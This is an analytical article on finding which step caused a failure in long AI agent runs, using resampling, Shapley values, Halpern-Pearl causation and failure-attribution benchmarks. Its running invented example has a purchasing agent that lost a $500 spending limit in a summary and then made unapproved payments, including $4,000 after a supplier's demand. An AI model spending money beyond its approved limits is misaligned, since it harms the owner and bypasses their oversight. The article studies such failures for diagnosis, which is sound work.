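P_before is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P_after is the outcome's probability once the juncture ends. T_juncture is the length of the juncture, T_after is the time from its end to the outcome, and ln is the natural logarithm. Dividing by 1 − ln P_after reduces the score when the outcome was still unlikely after the juncture.

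Capoccia and Kelemen rate the leverage of January 1933 in Germany, for example, as very high, because one month of decisions led to a regime that lasted twelve years. The historian Henry Turner argues that about a dozen people could still have chosen a military government over Hitler that month. Capoccia and Kelemen also point out that a decision made years before an outcome that raised its probability from 0.1 to 0.6 could matter more than one made a few hours before that raised it from 0.9 to 0.95. Even without the time factor, the earlier decision scores about 0.33 and the later one about 0.05.

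Capoccia and Kelemen's comparison of two steps in the growth of European law is closer to the dispute about the supplier. In 1958 the Treaty of Rome let national courts refer questions about European law to the European Court of Justice. A junior German customs official had suggested the provision, and no government foresaw that it would give the court a steady flow of cases and many allies among national judges. In 1963 and 1964 the court ruled that European law gave individuals rights and overrode national laws. Those rulings were necessary for what followed, but the court had a lasting motive and plenty of opportunities to make them, so it might well have made them later if it hadn't made them then. They therefore call the provision a critical juncture but doubt that the rulings were one.

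In the invented case, the first part of the formula gives about 0.36 for the compaction and 0.17 for the supplier's demand. That comparison seems reasonable, but the time factor causes problems. If the compaction took two minutes and the payment came two days later, the factor is about 7.3. If only the ten seconds in which the model wrote the summary count, the factor for the same run is about 9.8. An hour-long exchange with the supplier that ended half an hour before the payment would get a negative score, which under this formula means it wasn't a critical juncture at all.

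The time factor makes more sense for institutions than for agents. A decade of upheaval can hardly be the critical juncture for something that happened a year later, but an agent may make its only real decision seconds before it acts. Capoccia and Kelemen don't expect anyone to calculate exact scores, and intend the formula to clarify what historians disagree about. For an agent run, it is probably better to report the jump and the time before the outcome separately.

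Capoccia and Kelemen also insist that a juncture can be critical even if nothing changes. In the 78 re-runs where the summary kept the limit, the outcome probability fell from 22% to about 8%. The same compaction could have dropped the limit. An owner who investigates only runs that end badly will never see these near misses, and may overlook how much depends on the summary.

### Redoing one step redoes all the later ones

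Shah instead measures a step's effect by resampling it and comparing the results with the original run. Suppose we apply this to every interaction in the invented case, including messages from other people. The original run ended in a payment, so each interaction's effect is 100% minus the outcome probability just before it.

| Re-runs start just before | Still end in the outcome | Effect (points) |
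|---|---|---|
| B: the owner's remark | 4% | 96 |
| C: the $620 payment and the thanks | 10% | 90 |
| D: the compaction | 22% | 78 |
| E: the supplier's demand | 71% | 29 |
| The $4,000 payment | 90% | 10 |

The owner's remark has the largest effect by this measure, although it barely changed the odds. This is because redoing day 2 also redoes days 3 to 6, so the summary is written again and may keep the limit this time. An early message about office hours would seem to have a large effect for the same reason.

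Shah recognises this problem and doesn't choose the step with the largest effect. The *point-of-commitment rule* chooses the latest step whose effect is still distinguishable from zero, meaning that the confidence interval for the effect excludes zero. Redoing that step can still rescue the run, but redoing anything later can't. The rule worked in Shah's three-step test, where the last step made no difference at all. (For steps that cause a failure only in combination, Shah uses a separate measure called the Shapley value.)

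In a real run, later steps may make a small difference, and the answer then depends on the number of re-runs. Suppose that 18 of 20 re-runs from just before the $4,000 payment end in the outcome. Shah calculates the interval for an effect with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results. About 12% of these samples would consist entirely of payments, so the 95% interval includes zero and the rule does not select the payment. It selects the supplier's demand instead, if about 14 of 20 re-runs from just before the demand end in the outcome. If 90 of 100 re-runs from just before the payment end in the outcome, almost no samples consist entirely of payments, so the interval excludes zero and the rule selects the payment.

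The point of commitment therefore tends to move later as the number of re-runs increases. If redoing the final decision prevented the payment only once in 200 attempts, a thousand re-runs would probably be enough to detect it, and the rule would again choose the final act, the obvious choice that the method was supposed to improve on.

Setting a minimum effect in advance prevents this drift towards the end. In the invented case, the answer is the supplier's demand with a minimum of 25 points and the compaction with a minimum of 50. More re-runs then make the answer more reliable without pushing it later, but someone still has to choose the minimum. A practical purpose makes that choice easier. For example, a company deciding where to add an approval check may want the last point at which intervening would still often help.

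Re-runs from just before and just after an interaction both redo everything that follows, so the difference between their outcome probabilities comes from that interaction. Comparing these neighbouring probabilities therefore avoids the original problem, and the jump between them is the better measure of what made the payment likely.

### What 590 compactions did

*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of real compactions. The model MiniMax-M3 worked on tasks in AppWorld and wrote its own summaries. At each of the 590 compactions, the researchers let the agent continue for up to five actions, with and without the new summary. They ran each version five times at the first compaction in a run and three times at later ones, for 4,640 continuations.

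They measured immediate trouble by counting actions that produced an error and actions that repeated an earlier call. These are early signs of difficulty, and an agent can often recover from them.

*Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes one compaction that happened after the agent had fetched a page of payment requests from a simulated version of the payment app Venmo. With the full text, the agent checked for a second page, found it empty and continued without errors or repeated calls in its first three actions. With the summary, it also checked for a second page, but in four of five continuations it then tried to use undefined variables that the summary had described, got an error and fetched the first page again. The summary caused an average of 1.8 extra problems within three actions, about five times the average for all 590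 compactions.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also report how the total builds up:

| Actions after the compaction | Average extra problems in total |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.51 |

The 95% range is 0.10 to 0.16 for the first figure and 0.43 to 0.59 for the last, so chance can't explain the growth. But these are running totals. The first action adds 0.13 problems, the second and third add about 0.11 each, and the fourth and fifth add about 0.08 each, partly because some continuations had finished the task by then. The harm persists for at least five actions without getting worse per action. The experiment didn't measure whether it would last for days, as the owner's theory about the purchasing agent requires.

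Min and colleagues also measured final results in a separate test, where the agent tried each of 168 AppWorld tasks twice. It succeeded in 85.7% of attempts with its full history and 71.4% with summaries written using OpenClaw's standard instructions. With summaries, the share of tasks it solved at least once fell from 94.0% to 83.3%, and the share it solved both times fell further, from 77.4% to 59.5%. Much of the damage was therefore to reliability, with the agent sometimes failing at tasks it could still do. An outcome probability is suited to measuring this kind of effect, which a single re-run could easily miss.

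Both tests used a limit of 4,096 tokens, which forced the agent to compact its text far more often than most real agents do.

Min and colleagues also tried a cheaper measure that doesn't involve carrying out any actions. They asked the model for its next action 24 times with each of several versions of the history, then compared how often it chose each action. Their measure of difference runs from 0, when the choices are equally common in both versions, to 1, when the two versions have no choices in common. The researchers compared three shortened histories with the full one:

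| How the history treated recent interactions | Difference from the full history |
|---|---|
| Kept word for word after the older summary | 0.149 |
| Combined with the older summary into a new one | 0.233 |
| Left out | 0.289 |

Leaving out the recent interactions increased the difference by 0.140, and summarising them increased it by 0.084. On this measure, the summary preserved about 40% of their influence on the next action. An investigator could use the same method to screen many interactions before doing full re-runs, though a large change in the next action might not affect the final outcome.

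### From an average to a single interaction

The average effect of 590 compactions is a poor guide to the effect of any one of them. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's analysis, 344 of the compactions seemed to cause extra problems within three actions, while the rest made no difference or seemed to help. Many of these individual results are unreliable because there were only three to five continuations of each version. The researchers randomly split the continuations from each compaction into two groups and calculated its effect in each. The two groups gave the same result (harm, help or no difference) only 55% of the time.

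They also tested whether they could predict harmful compactions from an agent's earlier behaviour, which would let an investigator skip the re-runs. Given one harmful and one harmless compaction, their best model rated the harmful one as riskier 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best policy that they considered easy to interpret would have blocked 16% of all compactions and prevented 21% of the harmful ones. Blocking the same number at random would have prevented about 16% of the harmful ones.

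Pakhomov and Nijkamp found almost no difference in harm between compactions that came after the agent had changed something important in an app, such as a user's data, and other compactions, once they allowed for the task, the length of the run and whether it was the first compaction. Before those adjustments, compactions after such a change seemed less harmful, with an average of 0.17 extra problems compared with 0.39 for the others. But they also tended to come later in a run, and the first compaction usually does more harm than later ones. An owner who compared many purchasing runs without re-running any of them could be misled in the same way.

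*Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) studies a single case and measures something closer to a lasting change in behaviour. The researchers restarted one coding agent from the same point many times. Three people or systems then scored whether the agent continued in the direction it had chosen before, without knowing which version they were seeing. It did so in all 15 runs without compaction, and in 24, 12 and 13 of 35 runs each with three different methods of compaction.

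A perfect 15 out of 15 is compatible with a true rate of about 80%, so the best method, at 69%, may not be much worse. The two weaker methods, at 34% and 37%, are clearly worse. The runs without compaction also used a different set-up of the model, which could account for some of the gap. Comparisons among the three compaction methods are safer. The best and worst differ by 34 points (24 runs against 12), give or take 22, so how the software shortened the text made a substantial difference to what this agent did next.

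## Joint causes, backup causes and gradual drift

In the invented case, the compaction on day 4 raised the chance of an unapproved payment by 49 points. But the agent had already paid $620 without asking, and the owner had thanked it. The compaction might have done much less harm if the agent had always asked first. A jump measures what an interaction added to everything before it, so it can't show whether something earlier made that interaction dangerous. It can also understate a cause that had a backup, and some runs have no decisive moment.

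### Two interactions that work together

To find out how C (the $620 payment and the thanks) combines with D (the compaction that dropped the limit), the investigator needs re-runs of all four combinations, with the supplier's demand arriving every time. Suppose they give these outcome probabilities:

| | Summary keeps the limit | Summary drops the limit (D) |
|---|---|---|
| No $620 payment or thanks | 5% | 35% |
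| $620 payment and thanks (C) | 10% | 90% |

Together, C and D raise the probability by 85 points, from 5% to 90%. Removing C alone lowers it by 55 points (to 35%), and removing D alone lowers it by 80 (to 10%), for a total of 135. Adding each one alone to a clean history gives a total of only 35 points, 5 from C and 30 from D. The remaining 50 points of the increase appear only when C and D occur together. Removing the causes one at a time counts those points twice, while adding them one at a time leaves them out.

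The Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members, counts them once. It takes what each interaction adds in every possible order and averages the results. With two interactions, each has one order in which it comes first and one in which it comes second:

share of C = ½ × [(10 − 5) + (90 − 35)] = 30 points

share of D = ½ × [(35 − 5) + (90 − 10)] = 55 points

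The shares now add up to 85. Each interaction gets the effect it has alone, plus half of the 50 points that need both.

Shah tested this method on an artificial run with three steps, which failed only if two of them both went wrong. The system held some steps at their original actions, redid the others and recorded how often the run still failed. Each of the two important steps went wrong 30% of the time when redone, so redoing both lowered the failure rate from 100% to 9%. Dividing that 91-point drop equally gives 45.5 points for each step. The system estimated 44 and 45 points, with almost nothing for the third step. Redoing one step at a time gave effects that added up to more than the total drop. The test shows that the system calculates Shapley values correctly in this small case, but not whether they are a good measure of causation.

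There are several reasons to doubt that they are, the most practical being that a share doesn't predict what a repair would achieve. D's share is 55 points, but a better summary would have lowered the outcome probability by 80 points. Someone deciding what to fix should use the 80-point figure.

Splitting the joint effect equally is also a convention. All 50 points disappear when either C or D is missing, so no re-run could show that each should get 25. The owner and the seller could still disagree about how to divide the points.

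The shares also depend on how the investigator divides the log. If the investigator splits C into the payment and the thanks, and neither has any effect without the other, the same formula gives D about 47 points and the payment and the thanks about 19 each. D loses 8 points although the run has not changed. This split also requires re-runs in which the owner thanks the agent for a payment it never made, which could confuse the agent.

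Finally, the number of combinations doubles with each new candidate, from 32 for five candidates to more than a million for twenty. Shah's system samples possible orders until it reaches its budget, so its shares become less precise as the list grows. For the purchasing agent, I would report the four percentages in the table and treat the shares as an optional summary.

### A backup that never had to act

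In 480 BC a Greek fleet defeated the Persians at Salamis. The historian Victor Davis Hanson argues that if the Greeks had lost, Persia would have absorbed Greek civilization, and Western culture would have died in its infancy or become almost unrecognizable. *Counterfactuals, Thought Experiments and Singular Causal Analysis in History* imagines instead that the Athenians would have escaped to Sicily after a defeat, that the Persians would have left them alone, and that Greek culture would have thrived there. In that case Greek culture would have survived whether or not the Greeks won at Salamis, even though the victory is how it actually survived.

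Philosophers call this *redundant causation*. Hanson argues against the possibility, claiming that Sicily and the other unoccupied parts of Greece could not have sustained the culture by themselves.

A similar backup could hide the effect of the compaction on day 4. Suppose that the purchasing agent compacted its text again on day 5. In the original run this did no further harm, because the limit had already gone. But had the day 4 summary kept the limit, the day 5 summary would have dropped it in 80% of re-runs. If the investigator repairs only the first summary, the outcome probability becomes:

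0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%

The repair lowers the probability by only 16 points, from 90% to 74%, which makes D look unimportant. Reading the re-runs would explain the small effect, because about 72 of the 74 payments in every 100 re-runs would follow a day 5 summary that had dropped the limit.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of *actual causation* that handles such cases. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, explain it with an example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim is perfect too, so the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw. The model has three rules:

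- Suzy's rock hits if she throws it.
- Billy's rock hits if he throws it and Suzy's rock doesn't hit.
- The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

Roughly, an event is an actual cause if the outcome depends on it once certain other facts are held fixed. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. A further condition rules out Billy's throw. For his throw to be a cause, the bottle would have to shatter without Suzy's throw even when the steps between his throw and the bottle are held at their actual values. It wouldn't, because his rock actually missed. Halpern later simplified the definition in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) by allowing other facts to be held only at their actual values.

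For the purchasing agent, the corresponding fact is that the day 5 compaction did not remove the limit. To hold it fixed, the investigator repairs the day 4 summary and makes sure that the limit also survives day 5. The outcome probability then falls from 90% to 10%, and D's effect is visible again. This is a realistic combination, since 20% of day 5 summaries would have kept the limit anyway. (The definition itself gives a yes or no answer in a model without chance, so using it with percentages is an extension.)

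Shapley values don't make this distinction. If the investigator applies them to the two compactions, D gets 48 points and the day 5 compaction gets 32, although the day 5 compaction removed nothing in the original run. Shapley values measure what each compaction could have contributed in different combinations, so they assign part of the harm to a backup cause even if it had no effect in the original run.

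However, the Halpern-Pearl definition needs a sufficiently detailed model. If the model records only who threw a rock, and not whose rock hit, Billy's throw also counts as a cause. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, accepts that two similar models can give different answers. He considers this an advantage because it turns an argument about the word "cause" into one about which model better describes the world. An agent's log helps settle that, since it shows what each summary dropped.

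Holding later facts fixed can also produce odd results. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) describes a game in which the definition treats a player's move as part of a cause, even though the player holds different cards in the imagined version. An investigator would make a similar mistake by keeping the agent's day 6 decision fixed while changing what it had read beforehand.

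### Counting the changes needed

Chockler and Halpern add a *degree of responsibility*, which measures how close an outcome came to depending on a particular cause:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (N + 1)

A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, changing any one of the winner's votes would reverse the result, so N is 0 and each of those votes has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before the result depends on any single vote, so each vote has a degree of 1/6.

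The same calculation works for a demand spread over many messages. Suppose the supplier sends thirty short messages and the agent pays once it has received at least twenty. If one message is removed, the agent still pays, but any message becomes decisive once ten others are missing. Each message therefore has a degree of 1/11.

On the simplest reading, D's degree of responsibility is one half, because the payment depends on D only after one other change, cancelling the day 5 compaction. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy's throw one half for the same reason. In their more detailed model, though, her degree is 1, because the only requirement is that Billy's rock doesn't hit. It didn't hit in reality either, so nothing has to change and N is zero. They return to one half if the model doesn't allow a perfectly accurate throw to miss. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*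 (2016) defines the degree by how many facts have to be held fixed, whether or not they change, which also gives one half.

The number doesn't measure how likely the backup was to work. D would get one half whether the second compaction dropped the limit almost every time or only occasionally. Chockler and Halpern point out that the number also doesn't measure moral responsibility, because it ignores intentions and the alternatives someone had.

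Whether to hold the backup fixed depends on what the owner wants to know. D explains why this agent lacked the limit on day 6, but repairing that summary alone wouldn't have prevented many payments. Reiss makes a similar point about Salamis. If Western values would have prevailed even without the victory, then the victory isn't evidence against the idea that they were bound to prevail. By the same standard, D is at most a minor turning point in this version of the case, though it is a cause of the payment.

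### The gradualist alternative

Sometimes no interaction deserves much of the credit, even after allowing for combinations and backups. García-Montoya and Mahoney describe *gradualist* explanations, in which many small, unexceptional causes push in the same direction until they produce a surprising outcome. They treat gradualist and critical-event explanations as rivals for any particular outcome, although each may be right about different outcomes. They also think a critical event is often not the best explanation. Their paper develops a method only for critical events and leaves gradualist explanations to later work.

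The gradualist explanation might fit another invented version of the case, in which the purchasing agent makes twenty small purchases over the six days. It gives the owner slightly less detail each time, and the owner approves each one with a single word. Each approval raises the outcome probability by 4 percentage points, so the twenty together take it from 10% to 90%. The owner could reread every message without finding one that looks like a mistake.

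The best evidence that agents decline gradually comes from experiments on memory. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgingBench, which tests whether agents can still use facts they learned in earlier sessions. The experiments covered ten memory systems and six models in about 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions. The paper distinguishes decline from accumulating material from decline that follows a particular event, such as a changed fact or a new model.

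Accumulation did a lot of damage in some systems. With GPT-4o mini, a memory that repeatedly rewrote itself had lost 88% of its facts by session 50. A simple search system kept everything, but its accuracy on facts that had never changed still fell by 37 points, because similar entries crowded out the right ones. It rarely answered "I don't know" and increasingly gave an answer that belonged to someone else.

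Single events also caused memory loss. At session 30, the researchers replaced the model that maintained the memory, then compared the results with runs that kept the old model. In the worst case, the replacement caused the loss of a further 64% of the stored facts. The search systems lost nothing because the model didn't write their memories.

Average reliability can decline smoothly even when each failure is sudden. If a hundred facts disappear from an agent's memory, each in a single rewrite but at different times, the share it remembers falls gradually. AgingBench shows that agents tend to become less reliable over many sessions, but an investigator who wants to know why one spending limit is missing still has to find the rewrite that dropped it.

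### Whether errors lead to more errors

Long runs can fail often even if the agent never gets worse. If it completes each step correctly with probability p and can't correct mistakes, it completes t steps correctly with probability pᵗ. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of at least one error passes 50% by step 69. The risk accumulates even if no early interaction made the later steps harder.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether past errors also make new ones more likely. The researchers gave models a list of words, each with a number, then sent one word per turn and asked the models to keep a running total of the numbers. They then replaced the models' earlier answers with ones in which a chosen share of the totals were wrong. They scored only the latest update, so continuing correctly from a wrong total didn't count as another mistake.

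The models were less accurate at turn 100 when the history contained more errors. The histories were equally long, so length alone can't explain the difference. Very large models were almost perfect after an error-free history, but they also got worse when the history contained errors. The Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected even when every previous answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers.

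Many agents now use reasoning models, so this effect may be weaker in them. Adding numbers is also very different from treating an unapproved payment as a precedent. Sinha and colleagues read existing records of failed runs from three more realistic benchmarks and judged that roughly 20%, 33% and 48% showed something similar, but they did not re-run the agents with cleaner histories.

In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed individual errors for longer. They inserted one false statement at turn 3 of a 15-turn conversation. It could then spread through the agent's memory, the simulated user's next question, both or neither. This is the same four-way design as the table for C and D.

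With both routes open, the share of next replies containing the false statement was 58 percentage points higher in one of the two models tested and 64 points higher in the other. Twelve turns after the error, the differences had fallen to 4 and 7 points. The effect of the memory route generally lasted longer. The error sometimes came back when the researchers asked about it directly, even after it had disappeared from ordinary replies.

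The combined effect of the two routes was usually about equal to the sum of their separate effects, or smaller, so they were closer to backups for each other than to joint causes like C and D. In a separate test with one of the models, the researchers made repairs three turns after the error. Repairing the conversation removed 27.5% of the remaining effect, repairing the memory removed 70.2%, and repairing both removed 98.3%.

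The models were small, and the researchers kept only the conversations in which the error had entered memory. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that every early mistake grows. A memory that the system rewrote after every turn gradually lost the error, just as rewriting can delete a spending limit, while a memory that stored each exchange separately tended to keep the error.

### How memory reinforces a behaviour

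An error is more likely to last if the agent keeps producing new copies of it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how an agent can store a record of faulty work, find it again during a later task, repeat the fault and store the new work as well. Deleting the original record then leaves the later faulty records in place. The paper doesn't treat this accumulation as inevitable, since maintenance can remove the later records too.

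In the invented case, the agent might save a note after day 3 saying that the owner was happy with a purchase it had made without asking. If it then made two more such purchases and added them to the note, the note would list three apparent precedents by day 6, although the owner would have thanked the agent for only one.

Rewriting a memory can make its claim stronger even without new examples. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) found that repeated rewriting increasingly changed the recorded timing of events and whether they were described as plans or facts. In one case, a woman's plan to build an academy became a statement that she was already building it. "The owner may want fewer questions" could become "the owner does not want questions" in the same way.

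In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested whether removing the original influence would undo a change. Tallam gave an agent a description of itself as decisive and brief, let it build up memories, and then restored its original, more careful description. The agent's score for decisive behaviour rose from 2.0 to 7.0, then fell only to 5.4, so about two-thirds of the change remained.

The result is suggestive, but the experiment used only five test tasks, and a language model did the scoring. The simulated users had also rewarded speed and confidence while the agent was building its memories. No version combined those users with the careful description from the start, so the memories might have made the agent more decisive even without the edited description.

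There is also good evidence that a failure after a long, messy history need not have a gradual cause. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 56.8% of later errors, and from 76.0% of later errors of the same type. A single memory can also have a large effect. In 150 cases, *StateWise* (2026) changed only one record in an agent's memory. The agent scored 80.7% on the main measure of outcomes when the record was correct, 45.3% when it was missing, and only modestly less than that when it was wrong.

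### Telling drift from a turning point

The outcome probability after each interaction gives the most direct evidence. In the version with twenty approvals, it rises steadily, without large jumps. With 100 re-runs from each point, the total rise is 80 points, give or take 8, so the investigator can be confident that something changed. But a 4-point step near the middle has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the same re-runs can't show that any particular approval mattered. Measuring one such step reliably would take around 1,200 re-runs on each side of it.

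The investigator only needs to rule out a large step, not measure every small one. With 100 re-runs, a measured step of 4 points could really be as large as 18, and with 400 it could be as large as about 11. If the investigator had decided beforehand that a turning point must be worth at least 25 points, either result would be evidence against a turning point at that step. The largest of the twenty steps is still worth checking with a fresh set of re-runs.

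A flat curve also supports the finding that there was no turning point, but its height matters:

- If the probability is already 90% at the start and stays there, the cause probably lies in the model, its instructions or the way the owner set it up.
- If it stays at 3% until the agent decides to pay, the payment was a rare accident. The only large jump comes at the final decision, and nothing earlier had made that decision likely.

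If the curve is flat, no uncertain event changed the odds, but the outcome may still have depended on an event that everyone expected, such as the supplier's demand.

Gradual behaviour can also have a sudden cause. Suppose the note from day 3 almost always leads the agent to make more unapproved purchases, and those purchases almost always lead to the $4,000 payment. The note would then be a turning point, even though the log would look like drift over several days. The probability of the payment would jump on day 3 and stay high, because most re-runs from that point would go on to include the purchases and the payment.

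Drift and backup causes can look alike at first because repairing one interaction may have little effect in either case. Repairing several at once helps to distinguish them. If the twenty approvals each add 4 points, replacing any ten with requests for more detail should lower the outcome probability from 90% to about 50%. In the case with two compactions, repairing the first lowers the probability to 74%, repairing the second leaves it at 90%, and repairing both lowers it to 10%. This pattern suggests that two specific interactions caused the outcome, even if the rest of the run looks long and gradual.

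## How well reading the transcript finds the cause

Most people who investigate a failed run can't re-run it. Instead, a person or a language model reads the finished transcript and names the step that caused the failure, which researchers call *failure attribution*. This takes far less computation than hundreds of re-runs, but the reader has to judge what the agent would have done otherwise without seeing it happen.

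### Ways of reading a transcript

The simplest method is to give a language model the whole transcript at once and ask for the faulty step. In step-by-step reading, the model goes through the transcript in order and stops when it thinks it has reached the decisive error. In binary search, the model decides which half of the transcript contains the error, then divides that half again until one step is left. Binary search takes few questions, but one early wrong answer excludes the faulty step from the rest of the search.

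*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIEF, a system that first turns the log into a graph. A language model divides the run into subtasks, notes what each agent observed, thought, did and got back, and links each step to the earlier steps whose output it used. For every subtask, it also writes down what success would have looked like. CHIEF then works backwards from the end, looking for subtasks that fell short, then for the agents responsible, then for their faulty steps.

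The last stage of CHIEF tries to separate causes from symptoms. Like FALAT, CHIEF moves the blame to an earlier step if that step explains the error, and drops errors that a later step repaired. When a team gets stuck in a loop, CHIEF blames the planner if it kept repeating the same command despite the errors, or the agent carrying out the commands if the planner kept changing its approach. Wang and colleagues call this stage "counterfactual attribution", but CHIEF infers the cause from the text without re-running any steps.

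Very long transcripts may not fit in a model's context window, so *SAFARI* gives the model tools to search the transcript and read parts of it. Models also tend to stop looking too soon. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 failed runs with a median length of 286,000 tokens. It measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of named causes that are correct with the share of actual causes that the model names. Urging the model to keep looking for evidence it hadn't examined raised its F1 from 0.471 to 0.608. Letting it continue without that direction gave only 0.479.

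### Learning from other runs

Some methods use a language model's internal activity instead of its written answer. As the model reads each step, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, and a much smaller program can learn patterns in them.

Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, trained such a program, OAT, on 100 successful runs. It learns how the numbers normally change from one step to the next, then flags steps in a failed run that depart from that pattern. It improved F1 over asking language models directly by 20% on the kind of task it had trained on and by 7% on unfamiliar ones, and it was 200 to 5,000 times faster. But an unusual step isn't necessarily a wrong one. In the invented purchasing case, the supplier's urgent demand would probably look unusual, while the compaction that dropped the $500 limit might look normal.

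SOAP learns from failed runs in which nobody has marked the faulty step. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, start from the observation that most steps are fine even in a failed run, so the common patterns mainly describe ordinary behaviour. Steps that fit selected patterns poorly get a high error score. But later steps often look worse than the mistake that led to them. In one run, a wrong click at step 12 took the browser to an irrelevant page, and the agent spent the following steps on failed attempts to recover. SOAP therefore passes some of the blame back:

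final score of step i = S(i) + γ × B(i)

S(i) is the step's own error score. B(i) is the average score of the later steps, weighted by how much attention the model paid to step i when it read them, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much B(i) counts. SOAP still uses some labels, since the researchers chose settings such as γ using a fifth of the labelled runs.

Other methods do train on marked steps. *AgenTracer* trains a small model on runs with deliberately inserted errors and on re-runs of failures. The method in *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) learns from 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs and ranked first on all four benchmarks in the paper's tests.

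### Scores on Who&When

This line of research began in 2025 with Who&When, the collection of 184 failed runs that Rafi and colleagues used to test FALAT. Studies usually score a method by the share of runs in which it names the exact step that annotators marked. Some also give credit for coming within five steps or for naming the right agent. According to Yeh and colleagues, even strong reasoning models initially found the marked step less than 15% of the time.

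Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues compared several methods on half of the collection:

| Method and model | Automatically assembled teams | Hand-built teams |
|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript, GPT-4o | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Step by step, GPT-4o | 20.6% | 13.8% |
| Binary search, GPT-4o | 22.2% | 4.6% |
| CHIEF, GPT-4o | 25.9% | 14.9% |
| ErrorProbe, GPT-4o | 38.6% | 21.8% |
| SOAP, Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% |

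ErrorProbe combines an analyser with a verifier. The second column covers only 29 runs, so SOAP's 34.5% is about ten correct answers. OAT, using the same Qwen model, scored 16.7% and 10.1%, but it is meant to flag a set of steps rather than a single one.

CHIEF's results show that a score can depend heavily on who runs the test. Its designers reported 52.0% accuracy on the first group and 29.3% on the second. The 52.0% is the highest published figure for that group among the methods described here. Rafi and colleagues got 37.3% and 17.0% with the same method. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tried it with three models, and its accuracy on hand-built teams ranged from 2.3% to 14.9%.

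### Scores on longer runs

Who&When runs average 22 steps. Those in LongRCA Bench, by Zhang and colleagues, have a median of 145, which is closer to what the owner of an agent that works for days would face. Its 1,140 failures arose naturally in coding, command-line work, travel planning, customer service and web tasks. In one, an agent recorded nightly hotel prices as totals for a two-night stay, and later checks corrected the food budget but not the hotel bill.

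The researchers' own method, RCTA, first summarises the transcript in segments to find suspicious steps, then retrieves the original text of those steps and any instructions that one agent gave another. If an agent faithfully carried out a wrong instruction, RCTA identifies the instruction as the cause. The table gives the percentage of exact matches, on the full benchmark for the first model and on a 200-run subset for the other two.

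| Method | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, all runs | GPT-5.6 Sol, subset | Kimi K3, subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript | 7.6 | 17.0 | 11.0 |
| Step by step | 5.3 | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| Binary search | 3.4 | 15.5 | 12.0 |
| FALAT | 2.8 | 14.0 | 18.0 |
| ECHO | 13.2 | 18.5 | 20.5 |
| RCTA | 24.1 | 30.0 | 31.5 |

ECHO summarises the transcript at several levels of detail and takes a vote among several analyses. The first column isn't directly comparable with the others, because travel planning makes up 60% of the full benchmark but only 20% of the subset. On the subset, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 7.5% when it read the whole transcript and 27.0% with RCTA. Stronger models help, but for DeepSeek, organising the evidence better helped more.

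RCTA also named the responsible agent in 51.1% of all runs, but always naming the agent most often at fault in each type of task would score 40.3%.

*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports similar difficulty on a benchmark of 486 annotated runs. Its method found the critical step in 34.1% of runs, compared with 25.7% when the same model answered directly. CHIEF scored 2.3% on the benchmark's long coding tasks.

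### When the benchmark gives away the answer

Researchers can avoid relying on annotators by causing the error themselves. *Who&When Pro* replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen point, injects an error there and lets the agent continue. This produced 12,326 failed runs in which the researchers know where they put the error.

However, the injection can leave traces. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined the benchmark's 311 text runs from an agent that plays household games. In 310 of them, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the injected error, so someone could find the error nearly every time by picking the last step with any reasoning, without reading it. A simple program that scored the words of each step separately found the error in all 311 runs. These included one where finding the error should require comparing two steps, because the agent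 declares a book ready to be placed although an earlier step noted that the book wasn't there. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found the error in 56–59% of the runs.

Xu and Gao then trained small models on these labels. The trained models scored at least 99.7%, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points when the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error. The untrained models lost at most 9 points. A near-perfect score on such a benchmark may therefore mean only that a method has learned how the researchers inserted the errors.

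Natural failures are harder to recognise from their wording than injected ones. On AFTraj, a benchmark that contains both, a program that saw only the words of the current step tied with GPT-4.1 at 50.3%. The program was right on 65.7% of the injected errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 was right on 48.1% and 54.5%. They tied only because about two-thirds of the errors in the test were injected. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes other test sets in which a step's position strongly predicts the label, but cautions that this alone doesn't prove that attribution methods lack skill.

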